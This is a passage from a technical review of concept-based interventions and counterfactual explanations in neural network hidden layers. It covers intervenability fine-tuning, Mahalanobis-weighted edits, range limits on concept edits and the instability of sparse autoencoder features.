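Here 𝓛ᶜ is the concept loss, which is small when the probe's output matches c′, and d is the Euclidean distance in the main experiments. The search starts at z and takes small gradient steps until z′ almost stops changing or it reaches the step limit. The later layers then compute a new prediction from z′.

Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the model returns the requested output. Laguna and colleagues fix λ in advance, so the probe's output may still fall short of c′ when the search ends. A counterfactual explanation describes an applicant with an income that the real applicant doesn't have, whereas a doctor who corrects a concept usually asks for the value that is true of the patient. In one illustration, a classifier mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, then names the right animal after the user corrects several concepts,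 including "fierce" and "timid". The same method can also change a correct answer of "grizzly bear" to "polar bear".

For test images the researchers know the correct label y, so they can measure whether edits help. They define a network's intervenability as the average fall in its prediction loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}^y(g(z), y) - \mathcal{L}^y(g(z'), y)\right]$$

Unlike validity, intervenability depends on what the later layers do with the edited state.

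### Which classifiers benefited

Laguna and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and six image datasets. In the animal and bird datasets, concepts are labeled by species, so every grizzly bear has the same labels. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, assigned them to images. For the X-rays, software extracted 13 concepts, such as pneumonia and fracture, from radiologists' reports, and the classifier predicted whether there was any finding.

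The main comparison was with concept bottleneck models (CBMs), networks that predict the concepts at an intermediate layer and base the final prediction on them alone. A post hoc CBM adds such a bottleneck to an already trained network. The researchers also trained the ordinary classifiers further. One version learned to predict the concepts alongside the label, and another received concept values as extra inputs to its later layers. The researchers' own method, fine-tuning for intervenability, trains the later layers on edited states.

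In each test they supplied the true values of more and more concepts and tracked how well the classifier predicted the label.

| Dataset | Examples | Concepts | Edits to the untuned classifier | Edits after fine-tuning for intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, all relevant concepts labelled | 50,000 | 30 | Helped, but much less than in a CBM | Helped about as much as in a CBM |
| Synthetic, most concepts unlabelled | 50,000 | 30 | Helped | Helped more |
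| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 85 | Helped | Helped more, and beat CBMs |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 11,788 | 112 | Helped | Helped considerably more |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 143 | Helped | Helped more |
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 54,276 | 13 | Did not help | Helped, and beat CBMs |
| CheXpert chest X-rays | 49,408 | 13 | Did not help | Helped, and beat CBMs |

On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 100 concepts, fine-tuning for intervenability again made edits more effective than the alternatives did. In the second synthetic test, 120 concepts determined the label but the researchers labelled only 30. The ordinary classifier did better than the CBM there, since the classifier's hidden states can carry information about the other 90. Edits made the post hoc CBM worse.

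The edits failed most clearly on the untuned X-ray classifiers. Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks may not rely strongly on the 13 concepts. The probe may also have been too inaccurate. Its average AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.743, compared with 0.991 for the animals. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) But the probes scored only 0.716 on the first synthetic dataset and 0.713 on CIFAR-10, where edits did help, so a mediocre AUROC does not by itself explain the failure. The edits may also have produced states that the later layers handled badly. The X-ray results include only the final predictions, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

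### How far the edited states move

In their appendix on plausibility, Laguna and colleagues note that some applications need edited states to be distributed like the original ones. One is conceptual counterfactual explanation, which searches for the concepts that would flip a prediction. They plotted the first two principal components of a batch of hidden states from the synthetic data, before and after editing. The edited states mostly stayed near the originals at λ = 0.2, but many lay visibly outside the original cloud at λ = 0.4.

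The main experiments use λ = 0.8, which the researchers describe as an average case and did not tune. They also tried values from 0.2 to 3.2 on the synthetic and animal data, and larger values made edits more effective. They advise tuning λ if plausibility matters, but on this evidence, lowering λ to keep the states plausible also makes edits less effective.

The threshold of 0.4 may not hold for other networks, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations and on how steeply the concept loss changes, and both differ between networks. But a larger λ never brings the optimal edited state closer to z. The synthetic states were already outside the cloud at 0.4, half the value used in the main experiments, so they were probably still outside it at 0.8.

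The first principal component is the direction in activation space along which the data vary most, and the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The synthetic classifier's hidden state has 256 numbers, so a plot of two components leaves out 254 directions. A state that is far from all the original ones on the plot is at least as far from them in the full space, because leaving out directions can't increase a distance. The plot at 0.4 is therefore good evidence that many edited states were unusual.

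The plot at 0.2 is much weaker evidence that the states remained plausible, because a state can look ordinary in the two plotted directions and be extreme in a third. The original states also vary most in the plotted directions, so a step of a given length is hardest to notice there. The plot compares the edited states with all the original states, so it cannot show whether a state edited to encode a concept resembles the states of inputs that have that concept.

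### The shortest edit and a more plausible one

With a linear probe, which the main experiments use, one can calculate the edits exactly. Suppose the probe computes a score wᵀz + b, where w holds the weight of each activation, and the edit δ has to change this score by m. The smallest Euclidean edit solves

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top \delta = m$$

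Any part of δ at right angles to w adds length without changing the score, so the best edit has no such part:

$$\delta_{\text{E}} = \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2} \, w$$

*Genesis Steering* (2026) also proves, for language models, that no step across a linear boundary is shorter than the perpendicular one. As *WAQS* (2026) points out, a linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so the direction of the edit does not depend on the state being edited. A nonlinear probe requires a new gradient for each state. Laguna and colleagues found that nonlinear probes made edits more effective on both the synthetic and the animal data.

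The calculation also shows that, for a single concept and a linear probe, λ determines how far the state moves along w but does not affect the direction. A smaller λ keeps the state closer to its starting point, but it cannot redirect the edit towards states that the network is more likely to produce.

To do that, the distance has to reflect how the activations vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses their covariance matrix Σ:

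$$d_M(z, z') = \sqrt{(z' - z)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z' - z)}$$

A step counts as short if it goes in a direction of large natural variation, and as long if it goes against a strong correlation. The smallest edit under this distance minimises δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, again subject to wᵀδ = m. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero makes Σ⁻¹δ proportional to w, so δ is proportional to Σw. The constraint then fixes its length:

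$$\delta_{\text{M}} = \frac{m}{w^\top \Sigma w} \, \Sigma w$$

The vector Σw contains the covariance of each activation with the probe's score. Activations that normally rise with the score also rise in the edit, even if the probe gives them no weight.

Consider a layer with only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The current state is (−1, −1). The probe reads the first activation, so w = (1, 0), and the target is +1, so m = 2. The Euclidean edit adds (2, 0). For the weighted edit, Σw = (1, 0.9) and wᵀΣw = 1, so it adds (2, 1.8). The squared Mahalanobis distance of a state from the mean is

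$$d_M^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 1.8 \, z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{0.19}$$

| | State | Euclidean length of edit | Activations changed | Mahalanobis distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1, −1) | – | – | 1.03 |
| Euclidean edit | (1, −1) | 2.00 | 1 | 4.47 |
| Covariance-weighted edit | (1, 0.8) | 2.69 | 2 | 1.03 |

Both edits are fully valid. If the activations follow a normal distribution, only about one state in 22,000 lies at least as far out as (1, −1), whereas more than half lie further out than (1, 0.8). The first edit is therefore less plausible than the second, though it is better on proximity and sparsity.

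It is no accident that the weighted edit ends up exactly as far from the mean as the original state. If s and s′ are the probe's score before and after the edit, measured from its average, then

$$d_M^2(\text{after}) = d_M^2(\text{before}) + \frac{s'^2 - s^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

By this measure, the weighted edit makes a state more unusual only if the requested score is more extreme than the old one. The Euclidean edit can do so even when the requested score is no more extreme.

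The example also shows how a principal component plot can hide an implausible state. The first component runs along the diagonal (1, 1), and the implausible state (1, −1) falls at its exact centre. The state stands out only on the second component, along which the activations hardly vary. A plot can show both components when there are two activations, but it has to leave most of them out when there are 256.

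The Euclidean edit is sparse here only because the probe uses a single activation. A typical probe gives some weight to every activation, so the edit changes them all. With a linear probe, the spread-adjusted distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend would put the whole edit on the one activation whose weight multiplied by its typical spread is largest. This distance would also ignore correlations between activations, because it adjusts for each activation's spread separately.

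### Which correlations an edit should follow

Researchers had already found that counterfactual explanations can produce unrealistic inputs. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) attributes some of these to methods that ignore correlations between features, and discusses adding a Mahalanobis distance term as a remedy. According to *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), DACE combines this distance with the local outlier factor, which can detect sparsely populated regions that a covariance matrix misses. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) measures distance from a point between the original input and the data's mean, which keeps the counterfactual near both. *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences*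 (2024) applies the Mahalanobis distance to learned features instead of pixels, then uses a generator to turn the changed features back into an image.

In a hidden layer, following the correlations has a cost, because the second activation in the example might encode a different concept. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that related concepts ought to change together. If a user tells the model that a bird is mainly yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too. Their model estimates a covariance matrix for the concept scores η, which it converts into probabilities. When the user sets the scores of some concepts S, the expected scores μ of the remaining concepts R change to

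$$\bar{\mu}_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{R,S} \, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} \, (\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

When only one concept is corrected, this is the weighted edit from the example. If the first score rises by 2 and the correlation is 0.9, the second rises by 1.8.

This makes sense for a birdwatcher who wants the right species with as few corrections as possible. It is less suitable for a researcher who wants to know whether the network uses the main colour, since the edit also changes the crown. Such an edit would score badly on the selectivity measure of Canby and colleagues because it disturbs another concept. Plausibility and selectivity conflict whenever two concepts are correlated in the data and the researcher wants to change only one of them.

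Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, choose the opposite weighting for language models. They want to protect the other features that a model reads from its hidden state, and they estimate the damage to those features as δᵀMδ, where M is the second-moment matrix of the activations. When the mean is zero, M equals Σ, so directions with high natural variation become the most expensive ones instead of the cheapest. Applied to the two-activation example, this cost produces the state (1, −2.8), at a Mahalanobis distance of 8.55. The second activation falls by 1.8 to compensate for the rise in the first, so the sum of the two barely changes. Any later computation that depends on the sum is safe, but the state is far more unusual than the one the Euclidean edit produces. (Their actual method also keeps the length of the hidden state fixed,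 which rules out some extreme solutions.)

They report that their weighted measure of edit size tracks a model's loss of accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But they obtained these correlations by varying the strength of the edits, and almost any measure of edit size would rise with strength. This does not show that their weighting predicts the loss of accuracy better than a Mahalanobis weighting would.

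Laguna and colleagues tried replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two states and ignores their lengths. With cosine distance, edits helped untuned classifiers visibly less on the synthetic and animal data, and slightly lowered the AUROC on the animal data. The researchers suggest choosing a distance that suits the network's activation space, but they did not test one based on covariance.

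### Follow-ups that limit the edit

The later methods that come closest to a plausibility requirement apply it to concept scores or to language models, not to the hidden-layer search of Laguna and colleagues. Vandenhirtz and colleagues keep the corrected scores inside a 99 per cent confidence region, which for their normal distribution means

$$(\eta'_S - \mu_S)^\top \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} (\eta'_S - \mu_S) \le \chi^2_{d,\,0.99}$$

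Here d is the number of corrected concepts, and χ² is the cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. The region is centred on the model's own prediction for the image, so the constraint limits how far the user's correction can depart from that prediction. This makes it closer to a proximity requirement with a Mahalanobis distance than to a test of whether scores like the corrected ones occur in the data.

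Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do compare edited states with a reference distribution. They move a language model's hidden state h along a fixed vector v, the difference between the average states with and without some behaviour, and choose the largest step α that satisfies

$$d_{M^+}(\mathrm{PCA}(h + \alpha v)) \le \epsilon$$

The method measures distance to the states of prompts that show the behaviour, and ε is the 95th percentile of such distances. If no step brings the state inside the limit, the method uses the step that comes closest. It therefore adapts the strength of the edit to each state but keeps the direction the same. In the two-activation example, a similar 95 per cent limit based on the overall distribution would stop the Euclidean edit when the first activation reached about 0.07, well short of the target of 1. Because the method measures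 distance after reducing the states to a few principal components, it can miss a departure in the directions it has discarded, as the plots can.

Another follow-up, *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), changes a concept by swapping existing scores, which keeps the new scores in their usual range. Two others, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) and *V-CEM* (2025), test whether concept edits still work when the input images contain noise. These tests cover unusual inputs, but an edit can also produce an unusual hidden state from an ordinary photograph.

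### Training the later layers on edited states

Fine-tuning for intervenability changes the network to suit the edits. Laguna and colleagues minimise the prediction loss after editing:

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}^y(g_\psi(z'), y)\right]$$

where ψ stands for the weights of the later layers and z′ is the solution of the edit problem. For each batch of examples, the encoder computes the hidden states. The procedure then picks half of the concepts at random, requests their true values, and keeps the probe's own predictions for the rest. It searches for the edited states, runs the later layers on them, and adjusts ψ to improve the predictions. The encoder and the probe stay fixed.

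A more general version would also train the encoder and add the ordinary loss on unedited states. But each change to the encoder would make the probe outdated, so the probe would need retraining inside the training loop. The simpler version avoids this retraining, and in most cases it did little harm to predictions without edits. On MIMIC-CXR, their AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.808, but the bird classifier's unedited predictions became visibly worse.

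Fine-tuning does not change the encoder or the probe, so a given request produces the same edited state before and after. If the encoder would never have produced that state on its own before fine-tuning, it still won't, but the later layers have now trained on many such states.

An implausible counterfactual for a loan application is hard to trust and hard to reach. Fine-tuning addresses the hidden-layer equivalent of the trust problem, because the later layers have learned to handle edited states. It doesn't address the equivalent of the reachability problem, because it doesn't make those states any more likely to occur.

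Fine-tuning also changes what we can conclude from a successful edit, though this doesn't matter to a doctor who only wants better predictions. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes intervenability as a practical test of whether a model uses concepts correctly. The test is informative about a network that hasn't been trained on edits. When the X-ray classifiers pass it only after fine-tuning, their later layers have learned to respond to the edits, but this is not evidence that the original classifiers relied on fractures or pneumonia.

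When Laguna and colleagues used cosine distance for both fine-tuning and testing, the fine-tuned classifiers benefited from the edits as much as they had with Euclidean distance, although the untuned classifiers did worse with cosine. This suggests that fine-tuning can adapt a network to edits based on a distance that originally suited it poorly.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of edit more directly in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They add a covariance matrix to an existing bird classifier and correct its concepts in two ways. A hard edit sets a concept's probability almost to 0 or 1, while a milder edit stays inside the confidence region. They summarise the classifier's accuracy over a series of corrections as a score between 0 and 1. In their experiment, which used a single dataset, hard edits scored 0.968 and milder ones 0.966 on a model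 trained without edits. After training on hard edits, the scores were 0.971 and 0.938. This training made the milder edits look clearly worse, even though it adjusted only the covariance matrix and not the later layers. A fair test of whether plausible edits work better therefore needs a network that has not already been trained on implausible ones.

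## Limits on how many concepts change and by how much

Laguna and colleagues let the user choose new concept values, then search for a hidden state that matches them. The search can also start from the output the network should have given and look for the concept changes that would have produced it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) use this approach in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* to explain classifiers' mistakes. If a network mistakes a zebra for an African hunting dog, the explanation might be that the picture needed more stripes. The method limits how many concepts the edit changes and how far it changes each one, so it applies two of the requirements for counterfactual explanations, sparsity and plausibility, directly to a hidden layer.

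### Adding concepts to a hidden state

The method needs a list of concepts. For photographs, Abid and colleagues listed 170, including objects such as beds and mirrors, textures such as stripes, and image qualities such as blur. For each concept they collected 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, recorded the hidden states at the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, and trained a linear probe to separate the two groups. They dropped two concepts whose probes had accuracy below 0.7.

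The weights of each probe, rescaled to length 1, form a concept vector cᵢ. The probe's score for a hidden state z is the margin

$$m_i = c_i^\top z + \phi_i$$

where φᵢ is a constant. A positive margin means that the probe detects the concept. Let dᵢᵐᵃˣ be the largest margin among the training examples. Adding one unit of a concept moves the state by this amount along cᵢ, and the method looks for the weights w, one per concept, that solve

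$$\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}\Big(g\big(z + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \, d_i^{\max} c_i\big),\, y\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}$$

The first term is the loss of the later layers g on the correct class y. The other two form an elastic-net penalty, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The α term makes the explanation sparse because it adds the same penalty for every unit of a concept, including the first. A weight therefore stays at zero unless changing that concept would lower the loss by more than 0.1 per unit.

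Abid and colleagues use "correctness" to mean getting the requested output, which the rest of the literature calls "validity". They use "validity" for the limits on w, which are better described as range limits because they keep each concept within a realistic range. Here "validity" has its usual meaning.

### Deriving the range limits

One rule is that an explanation should not add a concept that the image already shows or remove one that it lacks. The largest allowed weight is therefore zero when the probe detects the concept, and the smallest is zero when it doesn't. These limits also help with sparsity, because after each gradient step the algorithm moves any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit. One limit is always zero, so many weights can end up at exactly zero.

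For an absent concept, the edited state should have no more of it than the most extreme training example:

$$c_i^\top (z + w_i \, d_i^{\max} c_i) + \phi_i \le d_i^{\max}$$

Because cᵢ has length 1, the left side equals mᵢ + wᵢdᵢᵐᵃˣ, so

$$w_i \le \frac{d_i^{\max} - m_i}{d_i^{\max}}$$

Suppose a photograph has a margin of −1 for snow, the largest margin in the training examples is 2, and each unit of the edit raises the margin by 2. The limit is then (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 units, because an edit of that size raises the photograph's margin from −1 to 2.

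For a concept that is present, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of (dᵢᵐⁱⁿ − mᵢ)/dᵢᵐᵃˣ, where dᵢᵐⁱⁿ is the smallest margin among the training examples. The edit can therefore reduce the concept only until its margin reaches that minimum.

Abid and colleagues show the benefit of the limits using a network whose training images showed dogs only with water or with a bed. When the network misclassifies a dog that is already in water, a simpler method without limits suggests adding both water and a bed. The full method ranks water much lower. They show this for a few images but do not measure how often it happens.

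### Twenty networks with planted faults

To test whether the explanations are correct, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks with known faults. Each network learned to recognise five kinds of animal from 750 images in which one animal always appeared with the same object or setting. In one network's training images, dogs appeared only in snow, and the network later recognised 76 per cent of dogs in snow but 12 per cent of dogs elsewhere. For each network, the researchers took 50 misclassified images that lacked the object or setting and checked whether the method ranked it among the top three concepts. The table gives averages over the 20 networks.

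| Method | Share of images with the planted concept in the top three | Median rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02 | 82.65 |
| Sensitivity to a tiny change in each concept | 0.003 | 76.5 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 0.73 | 4.63 |
| Adding one unit of each concept separately | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| Full method | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Full method on a network without the fault | 0.04 | 32.3 |

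The full method reached at least 0.90 on 17 of the 20 networks. Its worst result was 0.70, for dogs that always appeared on grass. With milder faults, it still found the planted concept in most scenarios once about a fifth of the animal's training images contained it.

These results support the use of concept vectors more than they support the limits on the edit. The fourth method in the table has no sparsity penalty or range limits, yet it scores nearly as well as the full method. It beat the full method on seven networks, tied on seven and lost on six. Most of the difference in the averages comes from one network, trained on dogs with chairs, where the scores were 0.36 and 0.98. Without that network, both methods average about 0.94. The test also measures only ranks, so it does not show how many concepts a typical explanation includes.

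The medical tests examined mistakes that had a suspected cause. One network, a skin-disease classifier, had trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. It misclassified 24 dark-skin test images of this condition, and in 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts with the largest negative weights, meaning that removing it would have helped. The other network had learned to detect collapsed lungs from frontal chest X-rays. When it misclassified 150 X-rays taken from the side, "lateral view" had the largest negative weight every time. Abid and colleagues report no comparison with images that the networks classified correctly, so it is unclear how often these concepts would receive large negative weights when they had not caused a mistake.

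Patients cannot act on an explanation that lighter skin would change the prediction, but developers can collect more images of dark skin. The skin-disease explanations also sometimes included irrelevant concepts such as "water" and "ashcan". The researchers suggest that the vectors for these concepts may resemble skin textures missing from the concept list, and they expect users to ignore them.

### When concepts overlap

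The range limits consider one concept at a time, which is a problem when concept vectors point in similar directions. If several weights change together, the new margin of concept i is

$$m'_i = m_i + \sum_j w_j \, d_j^{\max} \, (c_i^\top c_j)$$

The dot product of two concept vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The derivation of the limit includes only the concept's own contribution.

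Suppose snow and mountains both have a margin of −1 and a maximum of 2, and their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each weight may be as high as 1.5. If both weights are 1.5, each margin rises by 3 from its own concept and by 1.8 from the other, and ends at 3.8, nearly twice the maximum. Equal weights can be no higher than about 0.94 if both margins are to stay within range.

| Cosine between snow and mountains | Both margins after adding 1.5 units of each | Mountain margin after adding 1.5 units of snow only |
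|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The last column shows a related problem with sparsity. With a cosine of 0.6, adding only snow raises the mountain margin from −1 to 0.8, so the mountain probe detects mountains. The explanation therefore lists only one of the two concepts that changed according to the probes.

The elastic-net penalty makes it somewhat more likely that two concepts will together change too much, even if each stays within its own limit. If the concepts have almost the same vector and maximum, one unit of either has about the same effect as half a unit of each. The α term is the same in both cases, but the β term is smaller for the even split. The penalty therefore slightly favours using both concepts, which is when separate limits are least reliable.

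Abid and colleagues do not report the cosines between their vectors or how often weights reach their limits, so the size of the problem in their experiments is unknown. But there are signs of overlap. For dogs in snow, the two highest-ranked concepts were sometimes "muzzle" and "dog", and for dogs with cars they could be "bus" and "truck". The researchers attribute this to concepts that occur together.

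Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a concept's vector entangled with another concept if it also separates images that show the other concept from images that don't. For example, a vector labelled "striped" might also encode red. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that features that often occur together in celebrity photographs, such as beards and neckties, have similar vectors. When they moved an image generator's hidden state along the necktie vector, some faces also gained a moustache or glasses.

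Erogullari and colleagues reduce the overlap by training all the concept vectors together with an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so the loss is zero when they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Adding a tie with the new necktie vector changed the rest of the face much less than before. Most of the vectors separated their concepts about as well as before, but some got worse, and the one for "young" got worse by the most. If Abid and colleagues' method used vectors like these, other concepts would contribute nothing and the separate limits would hold exactly.

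Another solution keeps the overlapping vectors and limits the margins jointly, which requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step instead of adjusting each weight separately. Either solution guarantees only that each margin is within its observed range. This is the hidden-layer version of domain-consistency, the weakest of the plausibility definitions that Karimi and colleagues distinguish. It would accept a state with the highest observed levels of both snow and beds, even if no image comes close to having both.

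### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

A loan application has separate features, such as income and debt, so anyone can count how many of them change. The obvious equivalent for a hidden layer is to count the activations that change, but the count depends on the choice of coordinates. Take a layer with four activations and an edit δ = (1, 0, 0, 0), which changes only one of them. A suitable rotation Q turns it into

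$$Q\delta = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Now all four activations change. If the next layer has weights W, replacing them with WQᵀ cancels the rotation:

$$W Q^\top Q (z + \delta) = W(z + \delta)$$

Rotation leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, with or without the edit. It also keeps the edit's length at 1, so proximity measured by Euclidean distance stays the same and only sparsity changes.

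*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) scores image counterfactuals with a measure that has this weakness. The measure compares the hidden representations of the original and the changed image. If Δ is the difference between them and d is the number of coordinates, then

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 / \lVert \Delta \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

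The example edit scores 1, the best possible, before the rotation and 0, the worst, after it. The measure is meant to reward edits that change only a few meaningful features, but it does so only if the coordinates correspond to such features.

The coordinates of a real network may not be completely arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that many layers apply a function to each activation separately, which can encourage features to line up with individual activations but doesn't guarantee it. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for such alignment in 12 language models, at points where the models do not apply a function of this kind. For each linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, they found the coordinate that best tracked it and measured the correlation on new examples.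 They then repeated the test after random rotations of the coordinates and after a rotation chosen to maximize the correlations.

On average, the original coordinates had higher correlations than randomly rotated ones for every type of property, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. Linear predictors of these properties also concentrated their weights on fewer coordinates before a random rotation than after it. However, the best rotation did far better than the original coordinates in every model. Counting changed activations is therefore somewhat informative, but it is a poor substitute for counting changed concepts.

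Abid and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the weights of named concepts. Rotating the hidden states and the concept vectors together leaves all the margins and cosines, and so the best weights w, unchanged. However, the number of concepts in an explanation still depends on the list, because several may be needed to replace one that is missing. When Abid and colleagues removed "bed" from the list and tested the network whose training images showed dogs only with beds, the highest-ranked concepts were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard.

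### Learned dictionaries of features

A researcher can also learn the list from the network. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, which typically contains many more vectors than the layer has activations:

$$z \approx b + \sum_j s_j v_j \quad \text{with most } s_j = 0$$

The vectors vⱼ are called features, and b is a constant vector. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, so one could define a sparse edit as an edit that changes only a few of the coefficients sⱼ.

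The dictionary depends partly on chance, which is a problem for this definition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to break up the activation space, not as a list of the features the model really uses.

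*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each, trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Many features recurred in nearly every dictionary, and these contributed most to reconstructing the hidden states and predicting the next word. A smaller group almost never recurred, but these unstable features covered much the same region of activation space each time, as if only the coordinates within it differed between dictionaries. The sparsity of an edit in that region therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

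Some of this ambiguity comes from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a dictionary trained only to reconstruct the hidden states cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. A single feature might then stand for both a dog and its muzzle. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the stricter goal that separate training runs with unlimited data should yield nearly the same dictionary, except for the order and sign of its features. It notes that older dictionary-learning methods often meet this goal, but current sparse autoencoders are unstable in practice.

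Even with a fixed dictionary, a sparse edit may not be valid. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes attempts to change which verb form a language model prefers by copying the values of five features from another sentence. In GPT-2, this failed on all 512 prompts with a standard dictionary. The most successful alternative had an average success rate of 9 per cent over three runs, with a range of 3 to 18 per cent. The edits kept the part of the hidden state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which may still have carried the original grammatical number.

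Topics may be easier to change. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed one feature at a time to make the language model Gemma 2 bring a topic such as baseball into its answers. With well-chosen features, this worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. They chose the feature for each topic by comparing features with tags that people had given to online posts, so the concept names still came from human labels, as they do for Abid and colleagues.

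Changing a single feature can also affect many others later in the network. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured this for 300 features in each of four language models by adding a feature at one layer and counting how many features changed noticeably at a later one. For a small edit of size a along feature f, the change in a later feature j is approximately

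$$\Delta u_j \approx a \, \nabla u_j(z)^\top v_f$$

so the edit has wide effects when v_f overlaps with directions that many later features respond to. Duan could partly predict which features would have fewer side effects from statistics computed before the edit, such as how closely a feature's vector resembles others in the dictionary. The best predictors varied from model to model. An edit can therefore be sparse in the layer where the researcher makes it and not in the layers that follow.

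### When the layer consists of named concepts

These difficulties largely disappear if the edited layer contains only concept values. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier with such a layer, trained to produce its own counterfactuals. In the paper's example, a knee X-ray shows bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the model diagnoses grade 2 arthritis. The model would give the same diagnosis without the spurs. The counterfactual for grade 1 keeps the spurs but has a normal joint space.

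To classify an image, the model first samples a latent code u, a short list of numbers that summarises the image. One network turns u into concept values c, and another predicts the class y from c alone. To explain why the class was not y′, the model samples a second code from a normal distribution that depends on everything so far:

$$u' \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(u, c, y, y'),\, \sigma(u, c, y, y')\big)$$

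The same two networks then turn u′ into counterfactual concept values c′ and a class. During training, the researchers pick y′ at random for each image. The loss has a validity term, which is lower when c′ leads to y′, and a proximity term, which is lower when the distributions of u and u′ are closer together. Sampling u′ several times gives several explanations, and using the centre of its distribution gives the most probable one.

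Dominici and colleagues tested the model on coloured shapes, pairs of handwritten digits that it had to add, and photographs of birds. Its counterfactuals led to the requested class 98.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 86.9 to 94.3 per cent for four existing methods applied to an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On the birds, with 118 concepts and 200 species, its rate was 99.0 per cent, compared with 66.2 to 95.2 per cent for the other methods.

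They score plausibility by comparing the counterfactual concept values with those that occur in the data, using intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is given without an exact formula and could mean two different things. If A and B are sets of complete concept vectors, a counterfactual adds to the overlap only if its exact combination of concepts occurs in the data. If they are the concepts present in two individual vectors, a counterfactual that partly matches a real combination also gets a partial score. For example, a counterfactual in the digit task might label the first digit as both 3 and 5 and the second as 4. This is impossible, but two of its three concepts match the real pair 3 and 4, so it would score 0.67 under the second reading. Only the first reading reliably excludes impossible combinations.

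For sparsity, they count how many concepts change and compare the average with the fewest changes that would reach a real example of the requested class. Because each concept is either present or absent, the number of changes is also a natural measure of distance, so sparsity and proximity coincide. Across the three datasets, the model's counterfactuals were the sparsest or close to it. (What the paper calls "proximity" is similarity to the training examples, which is usually a measure of plausibility.)

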